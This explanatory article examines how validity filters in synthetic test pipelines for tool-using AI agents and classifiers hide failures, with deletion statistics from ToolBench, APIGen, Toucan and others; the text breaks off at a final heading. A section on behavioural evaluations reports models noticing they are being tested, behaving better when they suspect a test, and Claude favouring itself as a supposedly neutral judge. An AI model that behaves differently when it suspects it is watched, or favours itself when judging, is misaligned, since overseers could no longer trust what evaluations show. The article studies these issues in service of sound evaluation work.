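# Validity filters on synthetic test inputs and the failures they exclude from view

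## What a validity filter is and how it can hide failures

Software developers test a program by running it on sample inputs and checking the results. Programs and large language models now generate many of those inputs, and some are faulty, such as a record that breaks off in the middle or a task that is impossible to complete. Many test pipelines therefore include a validity filter, which is a rule, program or model that deletes the generated inputs it judges invalid (the discards) before the system under test is scored. Filtering keeps developers from blaming the system for the generator's errors, but it can also remove the kind of input on which the system would have failed in real use.

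Suppose a shop wants to test a customer-service agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling outside programs, or tools. One tool looks up orders in a database. To avoid using real customers' data, the shop has another model write 1,000 tool responses, the data that the agent receives after a lookup. The shop then checks them against a schema, a formal statement of which fields a response must contain and what type each must have. It deletes the 150 that fail, some because they lack the order's status and others because they give the price in words. The agent mishandles 43 of the remaining 850, so the shop reports a failure rate of 5%. That figure covers only the 850 responses that passed the check. Over all 1,000, the rate would be 4.3% if the agent handled every deleted response correctly and 19.3% if it handled none of them correctly.

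*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) divides the system that produces an agent's score into test cases, an input generator, and an oracle that decides whether each run passed. A validity filter sits between the generator and the agent, and the score alone doesn't show which inputs it removed.

### The agent loop and where bad data enters

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what shape their inputs and outputs take, and the model determines when to call them. The application sends the model a user's request and a description of each tool. The model either answers or produces a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The application runs the operation, adds the tool response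 to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The model has no access to the code behind a tool, so its only information about the tool comes from the description and the response.

Off-nominal inputs, which fall outside the conditions a system's designers planned for, can enter at each of these points. A user may leave the order number out of a request, a tool description may still list a parameter that the provider has renamed, or a tool response may arrive empty. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that deliberately alters agents' inputs, adds two more entry points, the policy documents that govern a task and the context an agent carries over from earlier turns. In its example, an outdated policy document leads an agent to approve a refund that current rules forbid.

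That refund illustrates a silent fault, which leaves the data well formed but makes it wrong, stale or incomplete. A visible fault produces an error code, a timeout or data that will not parse. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort nine kinds of tool failure. Six give an explicit signal: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authentication errors, malformed responses and schema drift, in which a tool's format changes while the agent is relying on it. Partial data, stale values and factual errors give no such signal. *When Tools Fail* (2026) likewise separates machine-readable exceptions from responses that have the expected structure but flawed content.

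Incomplete data may or may not pass a validity filter. A JSON record cut off mid-field will not parse, but a list missing one of its six items looks normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, created silent faults like this by dropping an element from a list or changing a number by 20 to 60 percent while keeping its type. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, replaced an order's status with another of the seven legal values. The altered record still satisfies the schema, but the false status changes what the shop's policy permits the agent to do.

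The shop's schema check would pass that record. The shop's 850 surviving responses are well formed, but some may still be wrong. Any failures that silent faults cause among these responses count towards the reported 5% if the oracle recognises them.

### Five grounds for deletion

Filters delete inputs for different reasons, and the reason determines which kinds of fault disappear from the test. The shop might delete an input on any of these grounds:

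| Ground | Example from the order-lookup test |
|---|---|
| Bad syntax | The response stops halfway through a JSON record |
| Schema violation | The JSON parses, but the required status field is missing |
| Broken precondition | The task concerns an order that the test database does not contain |
| Unrealistic content | A private customer has ordered 9,000 kettles for a one-room flat |
| No solution | The customer wants a refund, and no combination of the agent's tools can issue one |

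Inputs that break a syntax or schema rule are malformed. A short program can detect them if a schema exists, but the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, makes schemas for tool outputs optional. *FinToolSyn* (2026), a pipeline that generates financial dialogues, rejects synthetic tools that break syntax or schema rules, as well as tools that return nothing or an HTTP error.

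Judging a precondition requires knowing the environment's state. *RODS* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, re-runs every reference tool call in a fresh environment and checks that each function in the reference solution is available to the agent. A language model then judges, among other things, whether the user's wording sounds natural. This last check concerns realism, for which there is no fixed rule. A solvability filter keeps only tasks that have a known successful solution. *ToolMATH* (2026) uses one so that benchmark errors are not counted as model errors. Even *AgentPerturb*, which is designed to disturb agents, uses a verifier model to reject an altered task unless at least one successful path remains.

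Syntax and schema checks remove visible faults, and a realism check can also remove silent ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool in which one model plays out scenarios to audit the behaviour of another, includes a classifier that flags implausible material and requests a rewrite before the audited model sees it. The rewrite excludes the original from the test just as deleting it would. Anthropic wants to stop models from noticing that they are in a test, and it lists inconsistent tool responses among the avoidable giveaways. But a stale cache can produce them in deployment too. The realism measures, which also included rewriting scenarios by hand, led several models to take less unprompted initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found a likely cause: the planted temptations had become less prominent, and some models now missed them.

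The number of discards on each ground depends on the generator. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that replays recorded tool outputs where it can and has a language model write the rest. Of 5,270 newly written JSON responses, 34 (0.65%) failed to parse. If the shop's generator made syntax errors at the same rate, they would account for only six or seven of the shop's 150 discards.

### The hidden share

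The arithmetic of what a filter hides follows from an older result on software reliability. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, start from the operational profile, which gives each possible input its probability of turning up in use. A program's failure probability is the sum of those probabilities over all the inputs on which it fails. A validity filter splits that sum in two. Let q be the share of deployment inputs that the filter would delete, r_v the failure rate on the inputs it would keep, and r_i the failure rate on those it would delete. The deployed failure rate is then

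R = (1 − q) · r_v + q · r_i

and the hidden share, the fraction of deployment failures that come from inputs the filter would have deleted, is

hidden share = q · r_i / R.

A filtered test estimates only r_v among the quantities in these formulas. Even that estimate holds only if the generated inputs that pass the filter resemble the inputs that arrive in use. Frankl and colleagues point out that when testers don't choose inputs according to the operational profile, the failure rate they observe has "no necessary relation" to the rate in operation.

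In this invented example, an agent fails on 5% of the inputs the filter keeps and 40% of those it deletes. Only q differs between the rows.

| q | r_v | r_i | R | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 40% | 5.7% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 12% | 67% |

The filtered test gives a failure rate of 5% in both cases. This slightly underestimates the rate for the deployment in the upper row. In the lower row, the true rate is more than twice as high, and two-thirds of the failures come from inputs missing from the test. The gap widens with repeated use. If failures are independent, an agent with a 5% failure rate has a 36% chance of handling 20 inputs without a failure, compared with 8% for an agent with a 12% failure rate.

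The value of q depends on what the shop's real database returns, and the shop can learn that only from deployment records. It can't use the filter's 15% deletion rate as q, because that rate measures only how much of the generator's output the filter rejected.

The share of inputs that would fail the filter also depends on whether a developer counts tool responses or whole tasks. If 2% of responses would fail, and a task takes ten independent calls, then about 18% of tasks contain at least one such response. Counting responses puts the developer in the upper row of the table, while counting tasks gives a result close to the lower row.

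The failure rate on broken inputs, r_i, is also meaningful only after someone has decided what the agent should do with them. In the model that Frankl and colleagues use, a program that receives an input outside its specification may do anything and still meet the specification. They add that developers can extend many specifications with required error responses. For the shop's agent, the extended specification might require it to retry a failed lookup once and then hand the customer to a human.

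Finally, the formula counts every failure equally, whether it is a wrong refund or a clumsy apology, so even a small share of hidden failures could include the most serious ones.

### What "exactly" would require

Critics of filtering can claim that filters remove exactly the cases in which deployed agents break, which is stronger than saying that filters hide some failures. For the stronger claim to be true, nearly all deployment failures would have to occur on inputs that the filter deletes (a hidden share close to 100%), and nearly all of those inputs would have to cause failures (an r_i close to 100%).

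The hidden share can be high when r_i is low, and vice versa. A filter that deleted every input would have a hidden share of 100%, but we would learn nothing from that about where agents break. A filter that deleted only one rare, fatal input would have an r_i of 100% but might hide almost none of the failures. In the lower row of the table, the hidden share is 67% and r_i is 40%, so the filter hides most of the failures but also removes many cases that don't fail.

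The condition on the hidden share is very hard to meet when q is small. Suppose q is 2% and every input the filter would delete causes a failure. For 90% of all failures to be hidden, the agent could fail on no more than 0.23% of the inputs the filter keeps, or about one in 440. Current agents fail far more often than that on difficult work. On the tasks Xu, Han and colleagues used, before any alterations, the best of their ten models scored 88.0 out of 100 on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and the best score on long tasks across software applications was 34.0. Routine customer service may well be easier, but if an agent often fails on clean inputs, a small class of deleted inputs cannot account for nearly all its failures.

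### Discards and real faults may differ

Saving the discarded inputs and running the agent on them would give its failure rate on the generator's mistakes. That rate may differ from r_i because malformed data in deployment has other causes, such as an overloaded server or a faulty software update.

Researchers on conventional software have found the same problem. To see how a system copes with a faulty component, testers often corrupt the values that the component passes on, for instance by flipping a bit or substituting an error code. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) compared this method with the effects of faults in the component's own code. The study planted faults modelled on field data in three widely used libraries and traced what reached the calling program. The planted faults corrupted more data than the usual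 imitations do, and when a library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted other data as well. A test that supplies only the error code leaves out that other corruption. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2020) concluded that testers also need to inject silent corruptions, which the component does not signal. Both studies concern libraries in C and C++, so they apply to tool responses only by analogy.

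*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared simulated tools with the live server of Lark, a workplace collaboration platform, using 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded and half of which had failed. A simulator built from the documentation alone matched the server's outcome in 29 cases. It rejected 13 calls that the server had accepted and accepted 8 that the server had rejected, and its error messages were generic templates, whereas the server's had specific codes. A simulator built from recorded calls, including deliberately invalid ones, matched the outcome in 47 cases. Generators can evidently imitate real faults much more closely when they have recorded examples to copy.

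Whether the mismatch raises or lowers the estimate is hard to predict. If the generator's errors are so crude that any agent would notice them, r_i is higher in use than on the discards. But the errors may also be stranger than anything a real server sends, which could make r_i lower in use. In the invented example with q at 20%, lowering r_i from 40% to 10% reduces the hidden share to 33%, and raising it to 70% increases the share to 78%.

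Developers and researchers have proposed three ways to handle invalid inputs. Some would discard them. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) argues that invalid inputs make a quality assessment unreliable, and *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that they can falsely inflate measures of test coverage. Others would keep them and score the agent on how it copes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) argues for deliberately injecting faults because benchmarks in which every tool works can mask brittleness. The third approach is to put the check in the deployed system, in line with the Model Context Protocol's advice that client software should validate tool results before passing them to the model.

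## What test-generation pipelines discard

The choice between these policies depends partly on what the pipelines discard. The most detailed counts of discards come from pipelines that build training data for teaching models to use tools. Their checks are not strictly validity filters, because a training pipeline doesn't score a system on its examples. But they are the same kinds of check, and some test builders start from tools that a training pipeline has already screened. Deleting test inputs limits what developers can find out about a model, whereas deleting training examples affects the model itself by limiting what it can learn.

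### Tools that fail a trial call

The largest deletions come before anyone has written a task. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang et al., 2023) introduced ToolBench, an early dataset for training and testing models on real APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The researchers collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer them. Some returned "not found" or internal errors, and after filtering for reliability the researchers kept 16,464, a cut of 69%. They filtered the APIs because a working tool is a precondition for a task that makes sense.

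Many of the APIs that passed ToolBench's filter failed when Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called them again for *StableToolBench*. GPT-4 wrote a call to each API, and 7,311 calls (44%) succeeded. Of the 9,153 that failed, 4,247 did so because ToolBench had processed its local copy of the documentation wrongly, and an agent should not be penalized for those errors. But another 2,426 calls failed because of connection problems and 591 because the API's parameters had changed, and a deployed agent can encounter both.

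The share deleted also depends on how many tries a tool gets. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2024) started from the same 16,464 APIs and kept 3,539 (21%). It dropped APIs that had badly parsed documentation, took no parameters, or timed out or returned an error on a test request. *ToolGrad* (2025) also started from ToolBench's library, but let an agent try each API up to ten times and change its arguments after an error. That left 15,368. APIGen's rules about documentation and parameters explain part of the gap. But an API that works only on the fourth attempt would pass ToolGrad's test and could easily fail APIGen's, so APIGen's filter may remove tools on which a careless agent would give up.

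Newer datasets draw on servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, began with about 2,800 of them and kept the 871 that they could reach over the web without third-party credentials. This step tested access, not validity, but it excluded widely used services such as Notion and GitHub. Next they ran test questions against each remaining server's tools and dropped servers whose tools returned error messages or didn't function. This validity check removed 43% of the remaining servers, leaving 495.

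The practice continues in 2026. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) started from 49,937 APIs. Its pipeline repairs what it can, using live responses to fill gaps in the documentation, and then removes APIs that are unreachable or prove unstable over time. For *C-World*, a system for building agents' training and test environments, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed tools that ran but returned errors or unusable output, and kept 5,571. They then added a software layer between the agent and the tools to inject timeouts, rate limits and corrupted results. Researchers can repeat these faults exactly across runs, which they can't do with a flaky server. However, the designers choose the faults, and the studies of conventional software described above found that injected faults can differ from real ones.

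### APIGen step by step

Once APIGen has its tools, it generates training examples, each consisting of a user's request and the tool call or calls that should answer it. Liu and colleagues set out to generate 40,000 examples with each of four language models and passed them through three checks. These are the counts for the generators with the most and the fewest deletions:

| Stage | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | DeepSeek-V2-Chat |
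|---|---|---|
| Generated | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Deleted by the format check | 4,311 | 817 |
| Deleted by the execution check | 15,496 | 3,359 |
| Deleted by the semantic check | 6,424 | 2,165 |
| Kept | 13,769 | 33,659 |

One of the paper's sample requests is for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris, which takes two calls to the same function. Suppose a generator writes only the call for Palo Alto. The format check parses the JSON, finds the required fields and confirms that the function and its arguments exist, so the example passes. The execution check runs the call and gets a forecast, so the example passes again. The semantic check gives another language model the request, the call and the result. That model should detect the missing call for Paris and reject the example. Liu and colleagues list such partial answers as a typical reason for rejection at this stage.

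The format check covers bad syntax and schema violations. The execution check is harder to classify because it deletes any example whose call fails, whatever the cause. Most of the causes that Liu and colleagues list are the generator's mistakes, such as a missing argument or a value of the wrong type. But they also list timeouts, and a correct call to a slow server can time out. The semantic check targets examples that are well formed but wrong. The error is often in the example's answer, whereas the shop described earlier was checking only the data its agent would receive.

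The same checks deleted 66% of one model's output and 16% of another's, which illustrates why a deletion rate can't stand in for q.

Liu and colleagues added the examples that had failed the execution and semantic checks back into the training data. The resulting models scored worse on a standard test of tool calling, and the smaller model's score fell more. This is good evidence for filtering training data, since a model trained on wrong answers is likely to learn some of them. It has little bearing on filtering test inputs, because no agent was tested on the discarded examples. Outsiders can't run that test with the released dataset either, because all of its roughly 60,000 examples passed the checks.

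Later pipelines have kept the general design. *GenesisFunc* (2026) combines fixed rules with a model that checks for semantic errors. One of the rules compares the assistant's reply with what the tool returned.

### Tasks with no known solution

Qin and colleagues also filtered the tasks in their training data. ChatGPT wrote nearly 200,000 instructions for the surviving APIs, then tried to carry out each one with real calls, backtracking when it got stuck. The researchers kept the 126,486 instructions for which it found a solution and deleted the other 36% or so. This solvability filter depends on what one model from 2023 could do. A deleted instruction may have been impossible or just too hard for ChatGPT, or its API may have been down that day.

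Guo and colleagues had a strong reason to filter StableToolBench's test set for solvability. Under ToolBench's scoring rules, an agent passed any task that the judging model, GPT-3.5, labeled unsolvable, whatever the agent had answered. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the number GPT-3.5 labeled solvable ranged from 116 to 168. An agent's score could therefore rise because GPT-3.5 had labeled more tasks unsolvable.

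Three stronger models judged whether each of the 1,100 test tasks was solvable, and only the 765 that counted as solvable were kept in the fixed test set. The models were told to call a task unsolvable if the user gave invalid information, such as a bad email address, or left out something essential, such as the name of the restaurant in a request for directions. Real users often do both, and a good agent would ask them for the correct details. When people checked a sample of 100 judgements, the three models were right between 71% and 82% of the time, so the 335 deleted tasks probably include some that an agent could have completed.

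The tasks that Guo and colleagues deleted remain in ToolBench. Agents had already attempted 37 of them, among the 200 tasks in the six runs, but the old scoring rule makes those results nearly useless as evidence of how agents cope with a flawed request. The filtered set is still in use, and *ParaTool* (2026) reports results on it.

Toucan reports that a model trained only on tasks its tools could solve became worse at recognizing when no tool was relevant. The main pipeline removes every run in which the agent made no tool call. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on single-turn data from this pipeline, and the share of cases in which it correctly refrained from calling an irrelevant tool fell from 68% to 47%. They then created another kind of off-nominal input, requests that the available tools could not satisfy, by shuffling the tool descriptions between tasks. When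 they added these requests to the training data, the score rose to 78%. This is one model on one benchmark, but the size of the changes suggests that the missing cases mattered.

### Error responses

Tools that pass a trial call can still fail later, while an agent is using them. Toucan's pipeline deletes runs in which this happens, along with runs in which the agent could not connect to the server. Xu and colleagues list graceful handling of tool failures among the skills that agents need, but the pipeline would also delete a run in which an agent hit an error, tried something else and finished the job. Live servers produced the responses in the dataset's 1.5 million runs, but the rule selects for runs in which those servers worked.

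StableToolBench replaces failed tool calls with successful responses. When an agent calls a tool, the benchmark first looks for a stored response to the same call, then tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 makes up a response. Guo and colleagues filled the store partly with recorded API responses from ToolBench's released training and test data, after removing those that contained words associated with errors, such as "rate limit", "timed out" or "not found". This left 2,393 of the 5,921 responses from ToolBench's test runs and 25,995 of the 58,105 from its training data. The researchers deliberately kept some less common errors for realism.

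These deletions are the closest any of the pipelines comes to recording what live tools send to agents, and more than half of the responses looked like errors. A well-run business system would surely return fewer. RapidAPI hosts many neglected services, and agents cause some errors themselves by sending bad arguments. The keyword rule is also crude. Its keywords include "connection", so as written it could reject a valid train timetable.

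GPT-4 is instructed that the error field in its made-up API responses "should remain empty", and that if the recorded examples are mostly error messages, it should use its judgement to write something relevant. Three human annotators compared made-up responses with real ones for 70 APIs and could not reliably tell them apart. Individual responses look realistic, but an agent working through the benchmark sees far fewer failures than it would with the real services.

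Guo and colleagues measured the difference by disabling a growing share of the working tools, so that calls to them returned only an error message. The agents' scores dropped considerably as more tools went down, but barely moved when the made-up responses were used. With those responses, a GPT-4 agent solved 69.7% of the tasks when every tool worked and 69.9% when half had failed. The responses were meant to keep scores stable, because researchers can't compare this year's model with last year's if the tools keep breaking. As a result, however, the benchmark's scores can't be used to distinguish an agent that copes with an outage from one that doesn't. The drop without the made-up responses somewhat overstates the agents' weakness, since no agent can finish a task when the only suitable tool is gone.

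A simulator can avoid hiding errors in this way. C-World also uses a model in place of live services, but Xi and colleagues give the model a description of the common failure modes for each category of tool.

### Scenarios in behavioural evaluations

Some evaluations use scenarios or questions to measure a model's dispositions, such as whether it flatters users or resists being shut down. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic made it common to have one language model write these inputs and another filter out the poor ones. A follow-up, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), first used people as the filter. Five crowdworkers rated each generated scenario, and the researchers rejected it if a majority found fault with it or if the raters could not agree. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-3 to accept or reject scenarios instead.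 Its training data included the crowdworkers' verdicts on 397 scenarios from an early batch that the researchers had discarded as lower in quality than the final one.

The researchers judged this filter mainly by the bad scenarios it let through. They cared less about the good ones it rejected, because it is easy to generate more. That makes sense if the rejected scenarios are much like their replacements, but if the filter keeps rejecting the same unusual kind of scenario, the tests will still lack that kind however many more are generated.

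Few projects check how many good items they throw away. *PADMÉ* (2026), which generates pairs of agent runs to test the models that grade agents, is an exception. Each pair has a label marking the better run, and human annotators judged a sample that included discarded pairs. A majority of annotators agreed with the label in 84.6% of the pairs that passed both filters. They agreed with only 14 of the 36 labels on pairs rejected by the first filter, so that filter was mostly removing bad pairs. For pairs rejected by the second filter, they agreed with 8 of 10 labels, close to the rate for pairs that passed. Ten pairs are too few to conclude that the second filter doesn't work, but 22 of the 46 rejected pairs in the sample had sound labels.

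Petri's realism check, described above, runs before any draft reaches the model under test. Anthropic has handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations. According to Meridian Labs, the current version has an optional filter that scores the realism of each draft message, tool response and system prompt from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, 0.6 by default, the draft goes back to the model that wrote it with an explanation of what made it look like a test. If the scoring model doesn't produce a usable score, the draft passes the filter.

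The filter does help hide the test from models. With the original version, Claude models mentioned being tested a median of 37% less often, and 47% less often when Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand. The filter is supposed to catch only avoidable slips in the surrounding details and leave alone anything the scenario needs, such as contradictory goals or unusual authority. Anthropic concedes that this distinction is not always clear and that the filter sometimes makes mistakes. Since the rejected drafts never reach the model under test, nobody knows how it would have responded to them. A newer add-on called Dish tries to hide the test in a different way, by running it with the system prompt and software that the model has in real deployment.

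*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, filters after the run instead. It generates many scenarios for a single behaviour and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judging model scores each transcript for the behaviour and for faults such as lack of realism, invalidity and signs that the target model suspected a test. Developers can drop transcripts with these faults and recalculate the result. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's software, and its judge still scores realism and awareness of the test.

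This order of events lets researchers compare a model's behaviour on the discards with its behaviour on everything else. Gupta and colleagues did so for 150 runs that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge. Dropping the faulty transcripts slightly raised the rate of self-favouring, so the model misbehaved less on the discards than on the rest (r_i < r_v in the notation above). Critics of filtering would predict the opposite. The comparison is confounded because the judge that flags faulty transcripts scores the model's replies along with the scenario. A model that suspects a test may behave well because of that suspicion, which then also gets its transcript discarded. The result also concerns a bias in judgement, and an agent that receives a truncated record could easily respond differently.

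### Deletion rates compared

The percentages below have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the filters by strictness. Toucan's figure leaves out servers excluded for access reasons.

| Pipeline and item | Purpose | Test applied | Share deleted | Discards available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, APIs | Training and testing | API works reliably | 69% of 53,190 | Not in the dataset |
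| ToolLLM, instructions | Training | ChatGPT finds a solution | 36% of about 197,000 | Not in the dataset |
| StableToolBench, tasks | Testing | Three models judge solvability | 30% of 1,100 | Yes, in ToolBench |
| StableToolBench, responses from test runs | Testing | No error keywords | 60% of 5,921 | Yes, in ToolBench's records |
| APIGen, examples | Training | Format, execution and meaning | 16% to 66%, depending on the generator | Not in the dataset |
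| Toucan, servers | Training | Tools answer without errors | 43% of 871 | Not in the dataset |
| Petri, draft messages | Testing | Realism, before the run | Not reported | Never shown to the tested model |
| Bloom, transcripts | Testing | Realism, validity and test awareness, after the run | Not reported | Yes, to whoever runs the test |

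## The case for discarding invalid inputs

Most of these pipelines delete inputs for practical reasons, such as keeping scores stable when the availability of live services changes. The argument from principle is that a test compares what a system did with what it should have done, so it measures something only if a correct behaviour exists for its input. Otherwise, a recorded failure is evidence of a bad test and gives no information about the system.

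### Contracts between software components

Programmers made a version of this argument long before language models. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Bertrand Meyer (1992) proposed that every routine, a piece of a program that other pieces can call, should have a contract. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee, and the postcondition is what the routine delivers in return. Meyer compares this to a Paris courier who charges 100 francs to deliver a parcel within four hours, provided it weighs no more than 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension. The courier has no obligation to deliver a parcel that exceeds these limits.

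If a caller breaks the precondition, the routine is "not bound to do anything", and the bug is the caller's. Meyer concluded that a routine should not check for the cases its precondition rules out. Textbooks often advised adding checks everywhere in case a caller made a mistake, but Meyer objected that every check is more code that can itself go wrong. A programmer who wants a routine to handle an odd input can weaken the precondition and write code for that case, which makes the routine responsible for it instead of the caller.

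Meyer built contracts into the Eiffel programming language, which lets a computer test Eiffel programs without human help. The AutoTest tool generates inputs, calls a routine with them and uses the contracts as its oracle, so a routine that breaks its postcondition fails. But sometimes AutoTest itself supplies an input that breaks the precondition. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) classes such a run as unresolved and says it teaches nothing about whether the software is correct, though it may suggest that the precondition is too strict. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) calls these runs "just wasting CPU cycles". The same input does count as a bug if one routine in the program passes it to another, because then the program has broken a contract.

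Testing that skips invalid calls can still find many faults. *Stateful Testing* (2011) reports that AutoTest found 95 faults in 520 hours, in 13 classes from two widely used Eiffel libraries. The skipped calls could not have revealed more, because under the contracts a routine's misbehaviour on those calls isn't a fault.

This reasoning only partly applies to agents. Eiffel Software explains in a tutorial that a contract governs how two software modules deal with each other, not how a module deals with a human or an external device. In lecture slides on the method, Gotshalks (2009) considers a routine whose precondition is that a person presses a numeric key, and calls it "wishful thinking". A program with such a routine needs an input subsystem to turn unreliable messages from outside into reliable ones. Similarly, the shop can't make it a precondition that customers give their order number.

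Malformed tool responses raise a different problem because the agent is the caller. If it requests an order from the database and the response has no status field, the database has broken its postcondition. The bug is in the database, but the agent still has obligations. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* lists the only sensible reactions to a failed call: try again, return to a consistent state and report the failure, or, rarely, continue because the alarm was false. It says the worst reaction is for a routine to fail to meet its own contract but return as if it had succeeded. An agent that approves a refund without receiving the order status does something very similar. The theory that justifies skipping some invalid inputs therefore also suggests how an agent should behave when a tool breaks its contract.

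### The oracle problem

Most software has no formal contracts, so testers need another way to decide what counts as correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The paper formally defines an oracle as a partial function from test runs to true or false, which means that an oracle gives a verdict on some runs and not on others.

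A program that reads handwritten digits can answer only 0 to 9. A tester takes an image of a 5 that the program reads correctly, and a generator alters the pixels until the program answers 6. The test's oracle assumes that the right answer is still 5, so it records a failure. If people still see a 5, the program has made a mistake. If the alterations have turned the image into a 6, the program is right, and the recorded failure is what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a false alarm. If the image has become a smear that no person can read, no digit is correct and the oracle should give no verdict.

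The smear is the ideal case for discarding, but only because the program has so few possible answers and "unreadable" isn't one of them. Dola notes that the specification for conventional software can include an error response for invalid inputs, while neural networks usually have no such output. An agent is closer to conventional software in this respect, because it can report an error, ask a question or decline to act.

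Some behaviour is wrong on any input. Barr and colleagues use the term "implicit oracle" for detecting obvious faults, such as crashes. A digit reader that crashes on a smear is faulty even though no digit would have been a correct answer. People might disagree about whether the shop's agent should retry or apologize when a lookup returns gibberish, but they would agree that it should not refund somebody else's order.

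### Invalid images and inflated coverage

In the early 2020s, Dola, Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa measured how much invalid inputs distort tests of image classifiers. They ran three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight networks that read either handwritten digits or house numbers in photographs. They judged the generated images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar kinds badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data. They set the cut-off for validity where it best separated the digits from pictures of something else, such as clothes.

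By this standard, 42% of the generated images were invalid on average, including everything that DeepConcolic produced. The invalid images also inflated neuron coverage, which measures a test's thoroughness by the share of a network's neurons it activates. In a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid images activated 36 neurons (69%), and adding its first 100 invalid images raised the total to 42 (81%). In conventional software, invalid inputs mainly exercise the code that checks for them, but a neural network uses many of the same neurons for valid and invalid images. Developers who aim for high coverage may therefore fill their tests with invalid images.

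Invalid images also waste time, because someone has to inspect each apparent failure. When Dola's team changed DeepXplore to search for images that were both misclassified and valid, the average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7 minutes.

### Valid images with the wrong answer

Riccio and Tonella checked automated validators against human judgement. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept only images whose classification differed from the expected label. They recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people looked at each image and either chose what it showed or marked it as invalid. Every survey included an easy image to catch people who weren't paying attention.

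Two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, classified 84% of the images as valid, and their results matched human judgments 78% of the time. Agreement would probably have been lower on the full set of images, because Riccio and Tonella dropped every image on which the two human assessors disagreed about validity, and these were presumably the hardest to judge. For house numbers, they made up between 24% and 32% of each generator's images.

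DAIV is the method from Dola's study, and SelfOracle is a similar detector first developed for self-driving cars. These are the results for house numbers, with the disputed images left out of the last two columns:

| Generator | Valid according to DAIV | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept the original digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
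| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

All the images were supposed to show a 5. Sinvad's usually looked like real house numbers, but the digit had often changed. The two people agreed on the validity of 74 of its 100 images and accepted 67 as valid. Only about six of those 67 still showed a 5, but the test had recorded all 100 images as failures. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of the valid images kept their digit.

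Deleting invalid images would leave most of these false alarms in place. A clear picture of a 1 with the label 5 is a valid input with the wrong expected answer. It resembles a silent fault in a tool response, except that the error is in the test. If the purpose of filtering is to avoid blaming the system for the tester's mistakes, checking the expected answers may help more than checking the inputs. APIGen's semantic check, described above, does this for tool calls.

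### Changes of meaning in text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines attacks that swap words in a text for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. Such an attack exposes an error only if the text keeps its meaning. In one film review, an attack called TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classification changed from positive to negative, as most readers would agree it should.

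Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". The average rating was 3.28. They then required the altered words and sentences to stay closer to the originals, using human ratings to set the thresholds, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

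Strict filtering may explain some of that drop. Thresholds tight enough to exclude most changes of meaning probably also exclude substitutions that preserve meaning and would have fooled the classifier. If so, the true rate of legitimate successes is between the two sets of figures.

The grammar checker accounted for little of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other rules, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points on each dataset. When they removed only the rule on similar words, it rose to between 53% and 87%. The similarity rules may already have excluded many ungrammatical changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a grammar check. But as with the house numbers, most of the problem seems to come from changes of meaning, which a check on form would miss.

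### When the filter deletes genuine errors

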